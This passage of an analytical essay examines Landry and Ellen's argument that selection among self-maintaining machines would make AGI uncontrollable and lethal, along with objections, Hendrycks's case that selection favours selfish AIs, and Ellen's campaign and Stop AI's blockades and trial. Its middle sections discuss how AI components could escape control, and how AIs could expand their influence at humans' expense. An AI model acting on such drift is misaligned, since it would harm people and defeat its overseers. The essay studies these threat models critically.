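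Landry then asks what people could offer the machines in exchange for keeping up the barrier. He divides human trade into physical labour, intellectual labour and reproduction. He argues that machines would do both kinds of labour better and have no use for human reproduction, so people would have nothing to trade.

Trade with AGI wouldn't guarantee people a living. An economist might object that both sides can gain even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to do. But horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, and their work was often no longer worth the cost of their feed. Landry's demand for a perfect barrier is harder to defend, since a machine that slips through needs time to multiply, and others could find and destroy it first.

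Linda Linsefors objected that this assumes an AI that doesn't already care about people. Parents, for example, look after babies who have nothing to trade. Landry replied that caring depends on physical needs. Any agent must take in energy to act, and an aligned one must use that energy in ways that support both itself and humans. He concluded that two agents' aims converge over time to the extent that they share a metabolism, and diverge to the extent that they don't.

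But sharing a metabolism can also cause conflict, as when two groups of people fight over a field because they need the same food. People also spend energy on things they have no physical use for, such as preserving old paintings. Landry's reply works only if selection would eventually eliminate such uses of energy in machines, so the barrier argument depends on the selection argument.

### Could AGI hold selection back?

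A commenter on *The Control Problem* proposed putting a single aligned AI in charge of the planet. This would remove the AI's rivals, but by Ellen's argument, selection would still act on the AI's own parts. The AI would still have to control them.

One proposal in the discussion of *The convergent dynamic we missed* is that many copies of an AI keep comparing their entire software and shut down any corrupted copy. If ten independent checkers each had a 1% chance of missing a fault, all ten would miss it once in 10^20 times. Ellen again answered that methods for correcting bits don't extend to neural networks or whole economies.

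The copies could still preserve an AI's original goals for a very long time. They would not be enough to judge newly learned code, which is supposed to differ from them, or hardware that runs the right software but has poisonous side effects. The AI would need other methods for those, but it could apply them while keeping its original goals.

Mitchell thought that AIs might also have lasting habits of restraint, as people do. Parents teach children to use the toilet, and most Hindus in India don't eat cows. An AI might have an instinct against pollution, and a society of AIs might have a culture that protects life. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and have evolved to listen to them, while cows give milk and need almost the same environment as we do. He said restraint among machines would have to be practically universal, because any machines without it could keep growing. But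 they can grow only if the other machines fail to stop them, and Mitchell expected a superintelligence to be far better at stopping them than people are.

Another objection is that machines could do most of their work elsewhere in the solar system, as Mitchell pointed out. Another commenter suggested that an aligned AI could build its industry on uninhabited planets. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might go, but selection would favour those that saved the resources needed to leave, and he thought that even a few more decades of machines on Earth would end human civilisation. This is a good reason not to expect machines to leave by themselves, but it is less convincing against an AI that can enforce a rule about where industry goes. Even so, AGI that grew out of a human economy would start with its factories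 on Earth.

A reader of Petillo's summary suggested that an aligned AI could shut itself down. The reader compared the AI to a villager who is bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. Landry objected that the story assumes the AI is aligned and stays aligned, which his argument denies. The reader answered that the villager does not stay safe and only has to act before he changes.

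Ellen and the reader were partly talking about different things. The reader meant an AI that wants what we want. Ellen's definition of alignment in *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (2025) requires control over AGI's components, as they change over time, so that they don't cause human extinction. By that definition, a well-meaning AI with uncontrolled parts is not aligned, though it might still be able to shut itself down.

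Petillo thought this would depend on when the AI discovered the problem. An AI still confined to a laboratory might only have to convince its operators that building such systems was a bad idea. But if it was already running industry around the world, shutting down could give an advantage to whichever parts were hardest to switch off.

### How long it would take

Life on Earth took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction, but Landry estimates that machines would take under 500. Ellen gives four reasons why machines would be faster. They would start with working code and factories, which they could put to new uses. Code spreads quickly because copying it moves very little matter. Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months. Finally, Earth's conditions are much further from what machines need than from what living things need, so machines would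 change them more.

The head start and the faster copying are good reasons to expect machines to evolve more quickly than animals, but the distance from ideal conditions is not, because it leaves more to change. The time needed also depends on the length of a generation. In the illustration above, 1,390 generations take less than four years if each lasts a day, about 116 years if each lasts a month, and 1,390 years if each lasts a year. If the variant's advantage is 0.1% instead of 1%, each of these periods is about ten times longer. By the end of that period the variant is common, but it may not have done much to the planet.

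Landry told Rutt, more loosely, that there was a very high probability of lethal toxicity within a thousand years. *Limits to Control* now says "long term" means hundreds of years in practice, whereas Ellen wrote decades to centuries in his 2023 essay.

One reader of Petillo's summary suspected that the argument worked only over infinite time. The reader thought that for the disaster to come sooner, AGI would have to be an "incompetent superintelligence" that put too little effort into monitoring itself. Petillo replied that the argument doesn't assume infinite time, and that AGI would fail however well it used its resources, because the task is impossible. His reply depends on step 5 of his summary, the unproven claim that AGI needs more control than any system could have.

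Another objection is that deliberate engineering already works much faster than natural selection, so AGI's planning should stay ahead of it. Ellen thinks speed matters less than how much each process covers. Humans designed the camera much faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself. Selection acts on every physical interaction, including those no designer considered. That breadth is an advantage, but eyes took millions of years to evolve, and Landry's estimate requires selection to be fast too.

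### Hendrycks on selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes a weaker argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which is that evolutionary forces could give the most influential AI agents selfish tendencies. By selfish he means traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that an AI can be selfish in this sense without malice. An AI that automates a task and puts many people out of work counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand also counts.

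Like Landry, Hendrycks thinks selection can work against humans without any AI intending harm. But he focuses mainly on which AI agents spread while people are still developing them, and on how competition weakens safety measures. This kind of selection is easier to study because companies already choose which AI systems to expand and which to retire. His argument also doesn't depend on machines needing a different environment, or on control being impossible.

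Hendrycks writes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competition and thwart natural selection. He also discusses ways to make selfish AIs less successful, along with their limitations. Landry and Ellen think such measures would come too late once machinery could maintain itself, so they want coordination to ensure that nobody builds AGI at all.

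## Ellen's campaign to stop AI development

Ellen hopes to get that coordination mainly from people who oppose AI companies for other reasons, whether or not they believe that AGI would end human life. He thinks they can restrict four things the companies need: data, work, uses and hardware. Artists and privacy advocates can try to stop companies from training models on their work and personal details. Workers and whistleblowers can resist shoddy automation, and consumer groups and auditors can challenge unsafe products. Environmentalists and people who live near data centres can oppose new ones.

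That makes allies easier to find, but they may settle for much less than Ellen wants. A newspaper might drop a lawsuit in return for a licence fee, and a town might accept a data centre that brings its own power supply. Each deal would remove an ally and let the company continue developing AI.

Ellen cites precedents to answer people who think nobody can stop AI. He quotes Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and argues that institutions have held back promising technologies more often than people realise. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Katja Grace, who gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example of successful coordination. One commenter replied that even a 1% chance of enormous benefits from AI would keep most people from supporting a halt. Ellen disagreed about people's motives but accepted that slowing progress by more than half in the next few years was highly unlikely.

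### Lawsuits, films and the fight over OpenAI's structure

In 2023, Ellen asked for money on Manifund, a public fundraising site for charitable projects, to prepare lawsuits against AI companies. He wanted court orders to stop the use of pirated data, the misuse of models and pollution from computing. A potential funder doubted that suing the companies would cause less conflict than cooperating with them, and would rather have paid him to lead a protest march. Ellen replied that lawsuits are an ordinary part of business and keep attention on specific harms. His Manifund account lists dozens of donations to AI Safety Camp and none to the lawsuit project.

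Ellen had a little more success with film. He helped arrange $50,000 for a well-known documentary maker working with a screenwriter who had advised the Writers Guild of America's committee on AI. But he thought a good film at that level would need at least $1 million.

The broadest alliance Ellen has pointed to opposed OpenAI's plan to move its assets from a non-profit into a company. It included the consumer group Public Citizen, Californian charities, former OpenAI employees and OpenAI's competitor Meta. Ellen was pleased that people who feared extinction were on the same side as people who thought AI was overhyped. After negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a revised plan in October 2025 that left the non-profit formally in control. The opposition may have helped win that concession, but it didn't stop OpenAI from building more powerful AI.

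Ellen has also looked for common ground with the political right. On LessWrong, where he posts as Remmelt, he shared a September 2025 article under the title "MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI". NatCon is an American conference of nationalist conservatives.

### Could pressure bankrupt OpenAI?

Ellen concentrated on OpenAI partly because he thought it was financially weak. Forecasters expected the company to lose $5 billion in 2024, and he estimated that it had to raise money at least every ten months to pay for computing. He argued that if lawsuits and public pressure forced OpenAI to stop harmful activities or pay for the damage, investors might refuse to fund the next round. OpenAI would then have to lay off engineers and cut its computing. Investors would lose confidence in other AI companies too, and campaigners could get laws passed to restrict the industry while it was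 weak.

He supported this by claiming that annual spending on deep learning exceeded revenue from it by more than half a trillion dollars. That figure is hard to believe, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent well under $300 billion on capital investment of every kind in 2024. But the general point doesn't depend on the figure, since a company that loses billions does need investors to keep believing in it.

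In May 2025, Ellen published a bet on whether the AI market would crash. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's rival Anthropic went public while seeking to justify a trillion-dollar valuation (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). A crash could still come, though it might only delay AGI. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies, but the survivors later built much larger ones. Ellen's plan therefore depends on campaigners using the industry's weakness after a crash to get laws passed that would outlast it.

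### His case against the AI safety community

Ellen objects that AI safety researchers and effective altruists helped create the companies he is trying to stop. He points out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, and that the careers charity 80,000 Hours advised talented engineers to work there. An alignment start-up also offered OpenAI the use of its supercomputer. He says similar things happened at DeepMind and Anthropic. In his view, the community had the most influence when these companies were young and needed its money, recruits and ideas, but it provided them and asked for too little in return.

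Ellen also thinks safety research helps companies sell dangerous products. He calls this "safety-washing", by which he means making a system look safe instead of limiting what it can do. In his view, some alignment researchers at OpenAI reassured the public that they could make AGI safe, while others produced shallow techniques that made its models easier to sell. One such technique is likely training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which turned a program that only continued a text into a usable chatbot.

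Ellen applies the criticism to his own programme, AI Safety Camp. He told donors that some of its former participants had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this was a reason not to fund it.

These examples show that the community helped the companies, but not how much difference the help made. Open Philanthropy's grant also came with a seat on OpenAI's board, which the grant's supporters hoped would make the company more careful. Without the grant, OpenAI might have had less contact with people worried about safety and still found the money elsewhere. Microsoft later invested more than $10 billion. Ellen's point about safety-washing is also limited, because a method that makes a chatbot easier to sell may also make it less harmful. It is still a fair warning to researchers who assume that anything labelled safety work reduces the danger.

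A donor named Austin told Ellen that he was hesitant to fund the camp because of its stop and pause projects. He disliked the polarisation they caused, and if he had to choose a side, he might prefer AGI to arrive sooner. Ellen answered that slowing AI down gives alignment researchers more time, so they need not see it as an attack on their work. He attributed the tension to researchers who indirectly help AI companies. Austin offered to donate anyway.

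By 2023, Ellen had given up on persuading the community through discussion. He said he had held more than a hundred conversations with people who then carried on as before, and that people who had trained for years in alignment were unlikely to change course. That may be true, but some of them had also heard his argument and found it weak.

### Stop and pause projects at AI Safety Camp

Ellen still works alongside people looking for technical solutions. At AI Safety Camp, he selects projects that aim to stop or pause AI, while his colleague Robert Kralisch handles other kinds. The camp hosted about five stop or pause projects a year in 2024 and 2025, along with roughly five times as many others, mostly in theoretical or applied safety. Linda Linsefors, who objected to Landry's barrier argument, used to organise the camp with them.

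Ellen asks that projects to stop or pause AI have a well-defined aim and take account of other communities' concerns about AI. He also likes technical work that exposes safety problems that companies would then have to fix. He is wary of projects that assume large AI models will be easy to make safe, because participants might later promote their solutions or sell them to companies. The camp's best-documented attempt to support Ellen's argument is the project with Sandberg to formalise it.

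The camp is cheap by the standards of AI research but has trouble covering its costs. Its tenth edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 to pay three organisers and $76,000 for stipends for project leaders and participants with low incomes. Ellen says its income has varied greatly from year to year, and that two of the weakest editions ran on very little money.

The camp launched a fundraiser for its twelfth edition in March 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund for work on long-term risks, offered to match donations. Ellen's Manifund account lists five donations to that edition, one of $40,000 and four totalling $290. Even if fully matched, these would cover less than half the cost of the tenth edition, although the camp may have had other income. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, so Ellen's programme has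 drawn on the small circle of donors he criticises.

### Stop AI blocks OpenAI's doors

Ellen's most confrontational work was with Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024. According to PauseAI US, which holds only legal protests, they founded the group because PauseAI US's leaders would not let them break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors.

In October 2024, Stop AI announced a peaceful sit-in at the gate of an OpenAI office, to begin at noon on the 21st. Ellen described himself as an organiser and wrote a commentary on the press release. He said the group was non-violent and refused to work with anyone who had other plans. Kirchner and Reichstadter would block the gate until police arrested them, and return after each release until a court jailed them to await trial. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for someone who breaks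 the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

The press release suggested that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. Ellen was more cautious, and thought a blockade could annoy OpenAI and attract attention, but that many other communities would then have to join in. He also hoped that winning in court would leave the group legally free to keep blocking the doors. But a jury's acquittal sets no precedent, so the protesters could have faced new charges for the next blockade.

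Members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. In the best-known blockade, on Saturday 22 February 2025, Reichstadter chained and locked the handles of the front doors with a steel chain, then sat down in front with others. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist groups criminal trial*. The chain therefore can't have interrupted much work. Police told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused to move, officers detained several and cut the chain.

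The activists' public warnings differed from Landry's argument. Kirchner warned at the February protest that something smarter than humans might eventually want something that led to our extinction, which is the more familiar worry about an AI's goals. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science for more than 40 years and took part in the blockade, later spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Ellen had written in 2024 that predictions of AGI within a year made no sense to him. The process he and Landry describe would take decades to centuries, which makes it a weak basis for pleading an emergency. Ellen had also expected the defendants to testify about harms already under way.

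### The alleged threat in November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. The company said in an internal message that it had information that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Authorities believed Kirchner had made the threats, according to KQED. He had missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Kirchner had already posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI.

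The next day, Stop AI alleged that Kirchner had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money. It said he had also renounced non-violence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI said it had expelled him, kept him from the money and warned the police and the companies, though it knew of no specific threat. It restated its commitment to non-violence and asked Kirchner to let the group know he was safe. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared.

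It is unclear whether Ellen still had a role in Stop AI by then. He publicised Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, and that December he wrote a post on a journalist's questions about a core organiser who had broken his commitment to non-violence and left the group. His current LessWrong and Manifund profiles list his position at AI Safety Camp but don't mention Stop AI.

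### The trial

Stop AI wanted a trial to put the danger of extinction before an ordinary jury. The group's defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage in November 2025, but a judge threw it out in December. Kaufmyn became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer planned to use a necessity defence.

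Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. Kaufmyn expected this to help her, but the jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). The judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech.

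The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quoted her as saying that the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans". She reported to jail in August. The conviction ended the hope that necessity would excuse this blockade, but it is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because jurors could believe Russell and still doubt that chaining the doors of an empty office would prevent any harm.

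### Would milder claims work better?

Some of the sharpest criticism of Stop AI came from people who shared its aim. Joseph Miller respected the activists for acting but strongly wished they would drop the claim that extinction was more than 99% likely. He pointed out that even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to preface any support by saying they disagreed with the claim. Stop AI could drop the figure and still demand a ban as a precaution.

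Another commenter thought the press release would make the group look like cranks, because it put the 99% figure in bold with red highlighting and readers who checked would find that only a small minority of experts agreed. Climate protesters, the commenter said, can point to a large body of scientific work. Ellen accepted most of the complaints about the writing. He had already admitted that the press release made a "reasoning leap" and that its range of expert estimates combined two surveys that didn't belong together.

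A third person answered that climate science doesn't support a substantial risk of human extinction either, yet groups such as Extinction Rebellion had won support. Others disputed whether Extinction Rebellion claims that climate change alone would wipe out humanity. The example shows that a movement can grow while making claims most experts reject. But climate activists who exaggerate the danger can still point to well-established evidence of serious harm, whereas Stop AI's 99% figure depends on Landry's disputed argument.

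Critics also objected to the blockades themselves. One asked for a cost-effectiveness analysis, and another predicted that such stunts would alienate people in Silicon Valley from the cause. Ellen preferred tactics with a record of success to what he called fragile estimates, and mentioned the 1963 Children's March against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. A defender of the blockades used a theory from Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. According to Hallam's theory, a protest can succeed even if most people dislike it, because it attracts the few who are willing to take risks, and the authorities must then either ignore the group, which lets it grow, or punish it, which wins it sympathy.

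If that theory applied to Stop AI, the group should have grown noticeably after two years of arrests. About 20 people came to its press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial opened, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. This is weak evidence against disruptive protest in general, since many movements stay small for years, but it does little to support Ellen's claim that the method works.

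### Late 2026

Stop AI still wants a permanent, international ban, but it has begun to direct its protests at San Francisco's City Hall as well as at AI companies. Kaufmyn hopes to win over the city's supervisors, starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knows from her time at City College. The supervisors can't ban AI worldwide, but their support might make the demand more respectable.

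On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the group also joined a much larger protest of more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters. The protesters called for a ban on AI systems that design and improve themselves. Pho reported that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors.

Another organisation, Irreplaceable, has come closer to the alliance Ellen described. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026, and on 20 October it organised rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) described signs about the power of technology companies and data centres' water use. But the protesters wanted a pause while Congress wrote rules for AI,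 whereas Ellen thinks no rules could make AGI safe.
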